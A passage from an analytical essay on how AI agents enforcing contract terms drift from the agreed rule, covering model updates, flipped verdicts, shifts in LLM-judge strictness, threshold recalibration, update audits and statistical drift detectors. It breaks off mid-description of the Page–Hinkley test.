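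The strongest argument on the other side is that the parties set a price for f_0. If 5% of parcels left with neighbours never reach the customer, the new standard makes the buyer pay for 50 more missing parcels in every 10,000, or $2,000 at $40 each. The buyer never agreed to carry that risk and gets nothing for it. A large seller may also have helped to change the trade's practice, in which case a term that follows the practice lets one party rewrite the deal. This side puts constancy first. Li and colleagues similarly argue that an agent must not silently rewrite a safety rule, even if experience shows that the rule is vague or too strict. They propose giving each rule a signed record of its text, scope, expiry date and version. Such a record protects only constancy, so an unchanged photograph rule would still release the 1,000 wrong payments.

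Two of the remedies that Reid and colleagues recommend also conflict here. Anchoring the meaning of key terms in the agents' instructions holds them to f_0, while periodically checking terms and standards against an external source would bring in the arbitrators' new view.

Holding the rule seems the better default for AI agents. The court's approach makes most sense when amendment is slow and the signatories are long dead, but two agents can ask their owners for consent the same day. International trade contracts already do something similar. They name an edition of Incoterms, the International Chamber of Commerce's rules that define when a seller has delivered, such as Incoterms 2020. A later edition doesn't change an existing contract unless the parties adopt it. In the truce, agreement between the two monitors may matter more than keeping the reading of "hostile act" constant or making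 it accurate, so a new reading should take effect for both at the same time or not at all.

A changed standard can determine whether later conduct is a breach, though the change itself is not one, because neither party did anything. If a courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour and the buyer refuses to pay, the buyer is in breach if the term follows the arbitrators, but entitled to refuse if the term is held to f_0.

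Joint drift complicates this, because conduct can become evidence of what a contract means. Under the Uniform Commercial Code, which governs sales of goods in most of the United States, if one party repeatedly performs in a certain way and the other knowingly accepts it without objection, that can help show what a term means or that a party has waived it. A buyer whose agent has paid for blurred photographs all year may therefore struggle to insist on sharp ones, especially if a court treats the agent's knowledge as the buyer's.

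## Model updates: one party's verdicts change

Joint drift takes months, but an owner can change an agent's rule in a minute by installing a new version of its model. Suppose both agents follow f_0 at signing and give the right verdict on 890 of the 1,000 parcels. The buyer then moves its agent to a newer model that detects finer details in the photographs, such as house numbers. On the same 1,000 parcels, the new version corrects 60 of the old errors and makes 50 new ones, so it gets 900 right.

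This is a criterion change, because only f_A has changed. The buyer's agent is now slightly more accurate, but its verdict has changed on 110 parcels, or 11%, so it fails the constancy test. The seller's agent still follows f_0, so the disagreement rate rises from zero to 11%. If both parties rented the same model, a provider update would change f_A and f_B together, and the agents would still agree, as in joint drift.

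A deal that lasts a year will probably outlast several versions of a model. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, counts five versions of Anthropic's Opus model between February and September 2026. Owners can't always keep using the old version. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, was using twelve models to grade essays when the provider of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, cut off access. The model had graded the Portuguese essays but not yet the English ones. Owners can easily notice that they have lost access, but they need a test to detect that a provider has replaced a model under the same name.

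### Two accurate agents can still disagree

With only two possible verdicts, two agents disagree exactly when one is right and the other is wrong. If e_A and e_B are their error rates and b is the share of events that both get wrong, then

disagreement rate = e_A + e_B − 2b

Two agents that are each 95% accurate never disagree if they make the same mistakes (b = 5%), and disagree on 10% of events if they never make the same mistake (b = 0). If their mistakes are independent, b is 0.25% and they disagree on 9.5% of events, close to the maximum. As with departures from f_0, testing each agent separately can't guarantee 95% agreement.

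The same reasoning applies to one agent before and after an update. Its gain in accuracy, g, is the share of verdicts that it corrects minus the share that it newly gets wrong, n. All changed verdicts fall into one of these two groups, so

share of changed verdicts = g + 2n

For the buyer's agent, this is 1% + 2 × 5% = 11%. Sheng and Lu (2026) remark in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* that people judge each new release almost entirely by its average accuracy. That average gives g but not n, so it doesn't show how many verdicts changed.

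Researchers call n the negative flip rate, the share of all cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) credit it to Yan and colleagues (2021).

This rate misses changes from one wrong verdict to another. Suppose the possible verdicts are "delivered", "damaged" and "not delivered", and a parcel arrives intact. The old version wrongly gave "not delivered", and the new one wrongly gives "damaged". This isn't a negative flip, because the old verdict was wrong too. But the seller's agent still gives "not delivered", so two sides that shared a mistake now disagree, perhaps over whether the buyer gets a full or a partial refund. Echterhoff and colleagues were thinking of users, who learn to work around a model's usual mistakes and are worse off when the mistakes change. They propose an extended rate that counts every case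 in which the new model is wrong and its answer differs from the old one.

The extended rate still leaves out corrections, which makes sense for a user, who is glad to have them. But a counterparty that still applies f_0 disagrees with each correction just as it does with each new error, and here there are 60 corrected parcels and 50 new errors. Two parties therefore need the share of all verdicts that changed. The owner can measure it by running both versions on the same events and comparing the verdicts, without anyone needing to know which are right.

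Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent negative flips. They trained a small add-on to the updated model, pulling its predictions towards the updated model's where the add-on was correct and towards the old model's where it was wrong. This removed up to 40% of negative flips, for instance when Llama 2 replaced Llama 1 on a test of language understanding. The method requires access to the model's weights, and it aims to keep the old model's correct verdicts rather than all of them. A party that wanted its verdicts to stay the same would have to train towards all the old ones, including those it knows are wrong.

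### How many answers flip

Sheng and Lu measured negative flips in six updates of openly available models. The table shows five of them. Gains are averaged across the tests and given in percentage points. The other columns give the percentage of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong.

| Update | Average gain | MMLU-Pro | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
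| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | +4 | 29.3 | 41.5 | 2.6 | 5.2 | 12.0 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | +6 | 29.1 | 29.4 | 8.1 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 10.1 |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | +7 | 28.3 | 30.2 | 23.6 | 55.2 | 23.3 | 14.0 |
| Qwen 2 to 2.5 | +9 | 27.4 | 44.9 | 4.2 | 6.1 | 10.4 | 11.7 |
| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | +20 | 24.7 | 47.2 | 4.9 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 12.9 |

MMLU-Pro and GPQA are multiple-choice tests, GSM8K and MATH are mathematics problems, and HumanEval and MBPP are programming tasks. The sixth update, from Llama 2 to Llama 3, raised scores by an average of 29 points. Sheng and Lu treat this update separately because the old model was much weaker.

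Their rate has a smaller denominator than Yan and colleagues' rate, since it covers only the questions that the old model got right. For example, Llama 3 answered 951 of 3,000 MMLU-Pro questions correctly, and Llama 3.1 got 277 of those wrong. That is 29.1% of the 951, but 9.2% of all questions. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, or 18 questions, so the update must also have corrected about 259 answers. In total, about 536 questions, or 18%, changed between right and wrong.

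These rates are probably higher than a capable agent would show on a familiar task. The models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the newest dates from April 2025. On MMLU-Pro they had to answer without reasoning first, and on GPQA they scored little better than the 25% expected from guessing. An update can easily change a lucky guess. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, Qwen 2.5 solved about 90%, and its successor got only 2.6% of those wrong.

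An owner who could predict which verdicts an update will change could send those cases to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu tested several signals for this, including the new model's confidence and measures of how far the two versions' outputs differ. Confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and easier mathematics. On harder mathematics and programming, comparing the probabilities that the two versions gave to an answer helped more often. No signal was best for every task or every update, and combining signals seldom beat the best single one.

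Even the good results depend on knowing which old answers were right. Among the MMLU-Pro questions that the old model got right, the new model was less confident in a flipped answer than in an unflipped one 82% to 85% of the time. Across all questions, this fell to between 59% and 63%, where 50% is chance. Sheng and Lu also simulated sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model in three examples. The most successful repaired 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 points. Another repaired 31% but replaced just as many correct new answers with wrong old ones.

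While the old version still runs, parties that care whether verdicts stay the same don't need to predict changes, because they can compare the two versions' verdicts directly. A predictor would be more useful after the provider withdraws the old version. But by then the signals that require both versions are also unavailable, so only the new model's confidence can be used.

### Stricter and more lenient judges

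Whether something counts as "delivered" or a "hostile act" depends on a standard that people chose, whereas a benchmark question has a right answer. Studies of language models that grade or rate other work are therefore a closer comparison for agreed terms, although they cover essays and research papers rather than contract terms. A delivery rule that requires a scan, a location and a photograph leaves less to judgement than "a good paper" does, so a model update would probably change fewer verdicts under it. Deciding what counts as a "hostile act" may be more like rating a paper.

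Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting any data. Twelve models from four providers each graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Five pairs of models were successive versions or generations from the same provider:

| Update | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
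| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five changes were larger than chance would explain. They went in both directions, even within the Sonnet line, so nobody could have corrected for them by assuming that newer models are stricter.

Judges are usually chosen by how well their scores correlate with human scores, which wouldn't have revealed these differences. All twelve models' scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, yet their average scores were up to 219 points apart. Correlation ignores constant differences, so taking 100 points off every score a model gives wouldn't change its correlation with the human scores. Sunkavalli had expected updates to change strictness but barely change a second measure, which does account for constant differences. Instead,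 the second measure changed clearly in four of the five updates.

Guo found larger changes in peer review. Twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed papers submitted to ICLR 2027, a machine learning conference, and rated each from 1 to 4. A rating of 3 or 4 is on the accept side. On 183 randomly drawn papers, Opus 4.6 put 62% on the accept side and Opus 5.5 put 10%. On 60 papers, Gemini 3.8 Flash put 68% on the accept side and Gemini 4 Hydrogen put 15%. No paper moved up in either comparison. Chance variation between runs can't explain this, because repeating the reviews with the same version moved at most 5 of about 24 papers onto or off the accept side.

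Of the eleven updates from one model generation to the next, six lowered the accept share by 25 to 71 points, and the other five changed it by 12 points or less. It is not yet known which versions are closer to the conference's own standard, because its decisions are not due until 16 December 2026.

Writing the intended strictness into the agreement may not prevent such a change. Guo told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted and asked them to rate accordingly. Opus 4.6 then put 92% of the papers on the accept side, and Opus 5.5 put 12%. On the papers that both versions reviewed, the gap was 79 percentage points.

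### Origin, order and resolution

An average can't show whether an update made an agent stricter about everything or changed its view of which cases are better. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate these possibilities with a simple model of how version v of a judge scores a case x:

s_v(x) = g_v(w_v · z(x) + b_v)

Here z(x) is a list of assessments, one for each criterion. For a parcel, the criteria might be how clear the photograph is and how closely the location matches the address. The weights w_v determine how much each criterion counts, and b_v is an offset added to every case. The function g_v turns the result into a score, and a better result always gives a higher score. An update can go wrong in three ways:

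- **Moved origin.** The offset b_v changes, so every case shifts in the same direction and the cases keep their order.
- **Changed order.** The relative weights in w_v change, so some pairs of cases swap places.
- **Lost resolution.** The function g_v becomes nearly flat, so good and bad cases get almost the same score.

Zhang and Yang looked for these failures in three updates of openly available models, using the models' scores for machine learning research proposals from a set of 348. The update from Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 mostly moved the origin. The new version was more lenient by about a third of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread), and it was more lenient with weak, middling and strong proposals alike.

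The update from Gemma 3 to Gemma 4 changed how the model ranked the proposals. Gemma 4 was stricter by 0.80 standard deviations on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on those they had rated highest. These changes mostly cancelled out, so the average moved by only 0.11. Gemma 4 also followed the human ratings more closely, so a change in ranking can be an improvement and still break an agreement.

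Mistral Small's scores for proposals varied less after the update from version 3.1 to 3.2, when 93% of them became the same number. The model still wrote a specific critique of each proposal, so a person who read only its explanations would have seen nothing wrong. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning restored some of the variation. When the same model reviewed code, its scores varied normally. A model that passes a test on one term may therefore fail on another, or on the same term when the instructions are worded differently.

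Zhang and Yang also tested whether the two versions scored proposals differently because they had different information. They gave both versions the same list of facts about each proposal, and the gap between their scores hardly narrowed. The lists covered only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers had found, so better evidence might narrow the gap further. Still, the result suggests that sharing information, which was the remedy for Alice in her basement when she hadn't seen what Bob had, won't make two versions of a model agree again.

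### What a new threshold can repair

An agent that gives scores uses a threshold to turn them into verdicts. Suppose the buyer's agent scores each parcel from 0 to 100 and calls it "delivered" if the score is 60 or more. Suppose also that its verdicts match f_0 exactly at signing. The table shows 1,000 parcels with four kinds of evidence and the scores they might get after each kind of update. All the numbers are invented.

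| Evidence | Parcels | Score at signing | Moved origin | Changed order | Lost resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in order | 700 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 70 |
| Blurred photograph | 80 | 70 | 55 | 50 | 70 |
| Closed locker | 100 | 50 | 35 | 70 | 70 |
| No photograph | 120 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 70 |
| Verdicts changed, threshold 60 | | | 80 | 180 | 220 |
| Verdicts changed, best threshold | | | 0 | 80 | 220 |

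When the origin moves, every score falls by 15, and the agent starts to reject parcels with blurred photographs. Lowering the threshold to 45 restores all the old verdicts.

When the order changes, lockers score higher than blurred photographs, so no threshold can accept the photographs and reject the lockers, as the agreed rule does. The buyer's best option is to raise the threshold above 70 and reject both, which still leaves 80 verdicts changed. When resolution is lost, a threshold can only accept all parcels or reject them all, so at least 220 verdicts change.

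In general, a threshold can restore f_0 only if the new version scores every event that f_0 accepts higher than any event that f_0 rejects. Events on the same side of the threshold can swap order without harm. For example, the new version could score lockers with no photograph above lockers with one and still reject both. A yes-or-no term therefore tolerates more changes in order than a full ranking does. Zhang and Yang prove that a single conversion from old scores to new ones can preserve the ranking of every case if the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive number. If the weights change in any other way and the cases are varied enough, some pairs of cases will always swap order.

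Real updates usually combine these changes. Zhang and Yang applied their method to GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. For 32.7% of proposals, one model's score reached 6 and the other's did not. Converting the old scores to the new scale reduced this to 19.1%, which is still almost four times the limit for two parties with a 5% tolerance.

Guo's results have a similar pattern, even though no paper moved up. A large increase in strictness can hide a change in ranking, because a paper may rise in the ranking and still fall below the acceptance line. Guo therefore also asked each version where a paper stood among all submissions and let each accept its own top 30%. On this measure, Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5 agreed on about 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 when Guo used the ratings. Agreement between the two Gemini versions rose from 27 to 50 of 60 papers. The remaining disagreements, about one paper in six,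 can't be due to a difference in overall strictness. Some are noise, since even two runs of the same Opus version don't rank papers identically.

A cutoff of this kind would be dangerous for parcels because it fixes how many the buyer's agent accepts. If the agent always accepted the top 80%, it would still pay for 800 parcels after the depot thefts had reduced arrivals to 600. It is safer to set the threshold using cases whose verdicts under f_0 are known.

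Sunkavalli tested that approach with essays that people had already scored, which the study calls anchors. With 100 anchors per version, the apparent drop of 133 points between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 shrank to 0.1 points on average. But correcting the average left many individual scores wrong. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite originally misgraded 57% of all essays, nearly always by failing essays that deserved to pass. After the correction, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%.

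When the parties' agents come from different providers, adjusting a threshold also leaves part of their disagreement in place. In Sunkavalli's data, about half of the variance due to the choice of model came from some models being stricter than others by a constant amount. Most of the rest came from models judging particular essays differently.

Moving a threshold also requires an agent that produces a score. Many agents built on language models return only a verdict, so their owners would have to adjust the instructions instead, and Guo's experiment with the 30% acceptance rate suggests that this is unreliable. If the owner can set a threshold that brings back the verdicts of f_0, this restores the agreement as signed, and the other party has no reason to object. Fitting the threshold to the other agent's current verdicts only makes the two agents' verdicts match, and both may then be far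 from f_0.

### An audit before the switch

The owner needs to know which kind of change an update brings before the new version decides anything. Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls to the models. Their test set has 48 proposals, of which 12 are sound, 12 have known flaws and 24 are ordinary, and both versions score them repeatedly. The audit then asks these questions in order:

1. Does the new version give more than half of the proposals the same score, or barely separate the sound ones from the flawed? If so, don't use it.
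2. Do the two versions rank the proposals less consistently than repeated runs of either version do? If so, score everything again with the new version or keep the old one.
3. Do more than 10% of the proposals cross the line for acceptance? If so, recalibrate the scores.

For the parcels, the buyer could use 12 clear deliveries, 12 clear failures and 24 ordinary cases. The advice to "score everything again" is hard to follow in a deal because the parties have already acted on the old verdicts. New verdicts on last year's parcels would reopen payments that both sides thought were settled. If the order has changed, the buyer can realistically keep the old version or ask the seller to amend f_0.

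Zhang and Yang's results also suggest that the second question is too sensitive for a yes-or-no term. In all three of their main updates, and in the GPT pair, the two versions agreed less with each other on how to rank proposals than repeated runs of either version did. A strict audit would never have reached the third question, yet Zhang and Yang treat both Qwen and the GPT pair as suitable for recalibration. Parties to a deal could ask instead whether any swaps cross the line between acceptance and rejection.

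The audit seems better at identifying the kind of change than its size. The GPT versions disagreed about acceptance on 12.5% of the 48 proposals, but on 32.7% of a larger set of 220. For Gemma, the small set overstated the change in average strictness. Zhang and Yang chose the cutoffs after seeing much of the data from the three main updates, then kept them fixed for the GPT pair and a pair of DeepSeek models. The audit recommended recalibration for both pairs. A larger rescore supported this for the GPT pair, but the DeepSeek pair had no such check. Nobody has yet tested the audit on an update in a working system.

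### Two editions of one definition

An agent's verdicts can also change because the definitions it reads have changed, even if its model has not. *The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes this problem in a system of AI agents that analyse factory data. The system did not ensure that the agents used the same version of the domain definitions, so one could work from version 1 of the list of production stations while another worked from version 2. Chethan noticed the problem while validating the system and gives no figure for how often it led to conflicting answers.

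A buyer and a seller would have the same problem if one of them loaded an amended definition of "delivered" a week before the other. The mismatch would be much easier to find than a change inside a model. If each agent states which edition of the definition it used along with its verdict, the difference shows immediately, even on parcels where both editions give the same answer.

Two agents can load the same edition and still respond to it differently. Sunkavalli had the models grade with reworded instructions meant to set the same standard. The order of the models from strictest to most lenient changed considerably in English but stayed nearly the same in Portuguese. An amendment that only tidies the wording of f_0 could therefore change one agent's verdicts more than the other's, even if both parties sign it and load it on the same day.

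## Sudden, gradual and recurring drift

A new model version can change an agent's verdicts overnight, while two agents that copy each other's readings may take a year to change as many. These are differences in the course of a drift over time, and they can occur with any of the kinds covered so far. Gama and colleagues distinguish four courses:

- In sudden drift, the new state replaces the old at once. The buyer installs a new model on 1 March, and from that day its agent accepts parcels in closed lockers.
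- In gradual drift, old and new alternate until the new takes over. The buyer sends a tenth of its parcels to the new model in the first month, half in the third and all of them in the sixth.
- In incremental drift, the change goes through many small steps. A truce monitor reads "near the line" as under 500 metres, then 505, then 510, and by the end of the year 600.
- In recurring drift, an earlier state comes back. Hunters shoot near the line every autumn, so a shot that meant an attack in June usually comes from a hunter in October.

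Gradual and incremental drift can look the same in monthly totals, but submitting the same case twice can reveal gradual drift. During a gradual change, one model may give a locker photograph the old verdict while the other gives it the new one. During an incremental change, each patrol gets only one verdict at any given time, possibly under a rule that nobody signed, such as a 550-metre threshold.

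Webb and colleagues use the names differently. They call drift gradual if the concept changes little within each short period, and they call the alternating kind "probabilistic drift". They concede that such categories depend on subjective thresholds, such as how quickly a change must happen to count as sudden, so they recommend measuring drift instead.

### Distance and path

Let D(t,u) be the distance between the states at times t and u. Webb and colleagues define four measures:

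- Magnitude = D(t,u)
- Duration = u − t
- Path length = lim_{n→∞} Σ_{k=0}^{n−1} D(t + k(u−t)/n, t + (k+1)(u−t)/n)
- Rate at time t = lim_{n→∞} n × D(t − 1/(2n), t + 1/(2n))

Path length is the sum of the changes over n equal pieces of the period, in the limit as n grows. The average rate is path length divided by duration. When changes are sudden, the average rate is more useful than the rate at one moment, because the latter is infinite at a jump.

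Webb and colleagues leave the choice of D open. For verdicts, D can be the share that changed between the two times, always measured on the mix of events at signing. Path length is then at least as large as magnitude and can be much larger.

Suppose f_0 rejects lockers, which hold a tenth of all parcels. The buyer's agent starts to accept them in April, stops in July, starts again in October and stops at the end of December. The path length for the year is 4 × 10% = 40%, and the average rate is 3.3 percentage points a month. The magnitude is zero, so a check every January would detect no change. But if the seller sends 1,000 parcels a month, 600 of the year's 12,000 parcels get the wrong verdict under f_0.

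Real updates can also reverse an earlier change. In Sunkavalli's essay study, agreement with the human scores rose by an estimated 0.025 to 0.059 from Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. It then fell by 0.090 to 0.128 from 4.5 to 4.6, so the total movement was larger than the net change.

### What speed changes

None of the three tests (constancy, agreement, accuracy) depends on how fast drift happens. If two agents come to disagree on 10% of parcels, they fail a test that requires 95% agreement, whether the drift took a night or a year. Speed does affect how many disputed verdicts build up before anyone notices.

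Suppose again that there are 1,000 parcels a month, and that the parties check at the end of each month whether their agents differed on more than 5% of them. The table compares a sudden change to 10% with steady changes that reach the same level.

| Course of the change | Disputed in the first year if nobody checks | Month in which the check fails | Disputed by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | 1,200 | 1 | 100 |
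| Steady over one year | 600 | 7 | 204 |
| Steady over two years | 300 | 13 | 352 |

The sudden change does the most damage in the first year unless there is a check, in which case the slow changes do more because they stay under the tolerance for months. A slow change that stopped at 4% would never fail the check and would produce 480 disputed parcels a year.

A sudden change is also easier to trace, because the records show a jump on one day and the parties can ask what either of them installed that day. A slow drift has no such date, so each side can plausibly blame the other.

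In the truce, a single disagreement may do the damage. If the monitors judge one event a day and suddenly start to disagree on 10% of events, the first disagreement comes after ten days on average. If the rate instead rises steadily to 10% over a year, the average is about eleven weeks, so gradual drift only delays the first disagreement.

### Twenty small updates

Suppose the buyer updates its agent often and tests each new version against the one before. An update passes if it changes no more than 2% of verdicts. Each update changes 1.5%, so every one passes.

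With two possible verdicts, an event now differs from f_0 if its verdict has flipped an odd number of times. If each update picks its 1.5% independently of the others, the share of events that differ after n updates is

(1 − (1 − 2 × 0.015)^n) / 2 = (1 − 0.97^n) / 2

If no two updates ever change the same event, the share is simply n × 1.5%.

| Updates | Change from previous version | Change from f_0, independent | Change from f_0, no overlap |
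|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 13.1% | 15.0% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 22.8% | 30.0% |

After 20 updates, between 23% and 30% of verdicts no longer follow the agreed rule, though the figure could be lower if later updates tend to undo earlier ones. A check against f_0 would have failed at the second update with the same 2% tolerance, or at the fourth with the 5% tolerance used for constancy so far. Such a check measures the magnitude of the drift, while the buyer's check measures each step of the path separately.

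Researchers who study model updates often compare each version only with the previous one. *Alteron* (2026), a tool for finding changes in how language classifiers behave, ran four versions on one fixed test set and stored their outputs, but it compared each version only with its predecessor. Comparing the last version with the first would have needed no further runs.

In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) proposes a check whose first stage closely resembles the buyer's. It approves an update without any labels if the two versions disagree on a small enough share of traffic. The approved version then becomes the baseline for the next. Balachandran proves that the chance of any false approval over an unlimited series of updates stays below a limit set in advance. But a correct approval means only that accuracy fell by less than the tolerance, so twenty correct approvals at 2%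 would still allow a total loss of almost 40 points.

Statisticians know this problem from drug trials, where a new drug may only have to be not much worse than the last one approved. They call the slow decline "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated it for diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They measured the share of sick patients that the software flagged and the share of healthy patients that it cleared. Each proposed version was 2.5 percentage points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, alternating which measure got worse. When a version had to pass a comparison only with the last approved one, both measures fell from about 79% to 72%. When it had to pass a comparison with the first version, both ended at about 78%.

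Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, measured the build-up in two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. They updated each model four times in a row, declaring before each update which questions it was meant to affect. After the fourth update, changes from the original model outside every declared area had reached 19.0% for Qwen and 41.1% for Llama. When they repeated the updates with "anchoring", which penalises the new model during training for departing from the old model's decisions on ordinary questions, the totals fell to 4.3% and 5.8%.

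Usama and Qadir also prove that this total is at most the sum of the undeclared changes from each update, and equals it only if the changes never overlap or reverse. In practice the sum is a poor estimate of the total. Adding the four separate guarantees for the anchored models gave limits of 12.0% and 17.6%, while testing the final model directly against the original gave 5.2% and 6.8%.

Random variation makes the sum even less accurate. Processing the same questions in different batches changed 0.7% of Qwen's decisions and 0.95% of Llama's, with no update to either model. About half of a measured 1.5% change could therefore be noise. Noise affects every comparison but doesn't build up from one version to the next, so adding up 20 measured changes would overstate the drift.

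### When the baseline should move

A fixed baseline causes false alarms when the parties change the terms deliberately. Suppose they sign an amendment that counts lockers as delivery. A tenth of verdicts should now change, so an agent that follows the amendment perfectly will fail every check against the original f_0. Raising the tolerance to 15% would stop the alarms, but an agent could then ignore the amendment, change its verdicts on 15% of other parcels and still pass.

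Usama and Qadir make the same argument about limits on total change. One of their updates taught the models a company rule to file science and technology news under business. The update changed 23.7% of Qwen's decisions about news topics, which made up 8.9% of all questions. That is 2.1% of all decisions, so a 2% limit would have blocked the update even if it had changed nothing else.

The parties can avoid this by splitting the check in two. For lockers, the baseline becomes the verdict in the amendment. For all other parcels, it stays at f_0 with the old tolerance. The baseline then changes only when both parties sign a change, so neither can move it just by installing something.

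The second half of the check is necessary because a narrow update can affect decisions it wasn't meant to change. The news update also changed 21.8% of Qwen's decisions on other subjects, partly because the model had learned to favour a particular answer letter. Shuffling the letters during training reduced this to 7.9%, and adding anchoring reduced it to 1.8%. A buyer that retrains its agent on the locker amendment could likewise change how the agent treats doorstep parcels.

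The parties also have to fix the area of change before the update. Otherwise an owner could define it afterwards to include whatever changed and report that nothing else did. Usama and Qadir propose that the developer publish a digital fingerprint of the declaration before training starts. They point out that regulators already accept changes declared in advance. The EU AI Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the first assessment covered, and the US Food and Drug Administration lets makers of medical devices specify future modifications. In a deal, the other party has to accept the declaration too, because a change that one owner only announces is still a criterion change.

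A fixed baseline can also fail to protect gains in accuracy. In a second simulation by Feng and colleagues, the first version was poor, and later versions improved and then alternately got worse and better. Software that only had to pass against the first version ended at about 75% on both measures, because it could lose its gains and still pass. Software that had to pass against the last approved version ended at 80%. Feng and colleagues propose testing each candidate against every version approved so far, which did well in both simulations. But *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that such methods control the error rate only if the data keep the same distribution throughout, which can't be guaranteed over a long deal.

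Constancy doesn't need this remedy, because f_0 is what the parties promised and not, like the first medical model, a minimum to improve on.

### Seasons and single nights

A baseline can also mislead because it covers too little of the year. Suppose the parties sign in March, and the buyer's agent rejects 25% of parcels that spring. In winter, night falls before the couriers finish, and many photographs are too dark to satisfy f_0, so rejections rise to 35%. A seller that compares winter with spring will suspect that the buyer has tightened its rule to avoid paying, although the agent still follows f_0.

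Averaging over the whole year doesn't solve this. With three dark months at 35% and nine others at 25%, the average is 27.5%, so winter is still 7.5 points above it. The seller needs to compare this winter with an earlier one, which a one-year deal doesn't contain, though the courier's older records might. The parties could also run this winter's parcels through the version of the agent that the buyer used at signing. If that version also rejects 35%, the season is the cause. If it rejects only 30%, the season explains only part of the increase, and the buyer's agent has also become stricter.

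In the truce, the autumn hunting would look like a wave of attacks to a monitor trained only on summer events. The date is useful evidence because the hunters return every year. Webb and colleagues observe that a cycle is inherently predictable only if something about it is fixed, such as its length or starting date. The parties could therefore write a legal hunting season into the truce in advance, for example by requiring a second sign of attack besides a gunshot during that season. They couldn't do the same for the first heavy snow, which comes at a different time each year.

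Webb and colleagues call the shortest changes blips, in which a different state appears very briefly and then disappears. Their example is the Cyber Monday sale, when an online shop's figures look unlike those of almost any other day. Fireworks on a national holiday would be a blip for the truce monitors. If a monitor retrained on that night's events, it might treat real explosions as harmless the next day, unless its owner restored the old version. If it didn't adapt, it might suspend the truce over the fireworks. The parties could exempt the holiday by name, but an attacker could then choose to attack that night.

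## Detecting drift from events and disputes

Two parties can detect a change before their yearly comparison by using a drift detector, which follows events as they come in and raises an alarm when recent ones differ from earlier ones by more than chance would explain. Some detectors count mistakes, which requires the correct verdicts. Others compare the evidence, so they work without verdicts but miss some of the most important changes.

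### Counting errors

The best-known way to count mistakes is the Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama and three co-authors published in 2004. It assumes that a model's error rate stays level or falls as long as its data come from the same source, so a clear rise suggests drift. After event number i, DDM updates the error rate so far, p_i, and the typical size of its chance variation, s_i:

s_i = √(p_i (1 − p_i) / i)

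The Drift Detection Method (DDM) tracks a model's error rate, p_i, and the standard deviation of that rate, s_i. It stores their values from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest as p_min and s_min. DDM gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3s_min.

Suppose the buyer's agent is wrong about 5% of its first 1,000 parcels, and this is the low point. Then s_min is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.69 percentage points, which puts the warning level near 6.4% and the alarm level near 7.1%. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, p_i climbs slowly because it averages over every event since the start. The warning comes after about 160 more parcels and the alarm after about 390. DDM is slower after a long calm period, so if the same change came after 10,000 parcels, the alarm would take about 960 more.

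Later methods change what is measured or how much history counts. EDDM, as Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, explain, measures the distance between successive errors. In this example, the average distance would shrink from 20 parcels to 10. This works better for gradual changes but makes the method more sensitive to noise. STEPD compares the latest events with all the older ones:

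T = (|r_o/n_o − r_r/n_r| − 0.5(1/n_o + 1/n_r)) / √(p̂(1 − p̂)(1/n_o + 1/n_r))

Here r is the number of correct verdicts, n is the number of events, p̂ is the overall share of correct verdicts, and the subscripts stand for "older" and "recent". With 50 errors in 1,000 older parcels and 20 in the latest 200, T is 2.6. A gap that large would occur by chance in about one in a hundred comparisons.

ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, doesn't require a fixed number of recent events. It keeps a window of events, tries different points at which to split it, and drops the older part if the two averages differ too much. The window therefore grows in calm periods and shrinks after a change. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, give the rule for a cut as

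|μ_old − μ_new| > 2ε, where ε = √(ln(4|W|/δ) / 2m)

|W| is the number of events in the window, m is the harmonic mean of the sizes of its two parts, and δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm. For two parts of 1,000 parcels each and a δ of 5%, the averages have to differ by more than 15 points, so a rise from 5% to 10% would not lead to a cut. The rule is this cautious because it allows for the most variable data possible. Common software uses a tighter version that takes account of how little a low error rate varies.

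### Adding up small excesses

The Page–Hinkley test goes back to a method for quality control in factories that E. S. Page proposed in 1954. Let x_t be 1 if the agent's verdict on event t is wrong and 0 if it is right. The test keeps a running sum:

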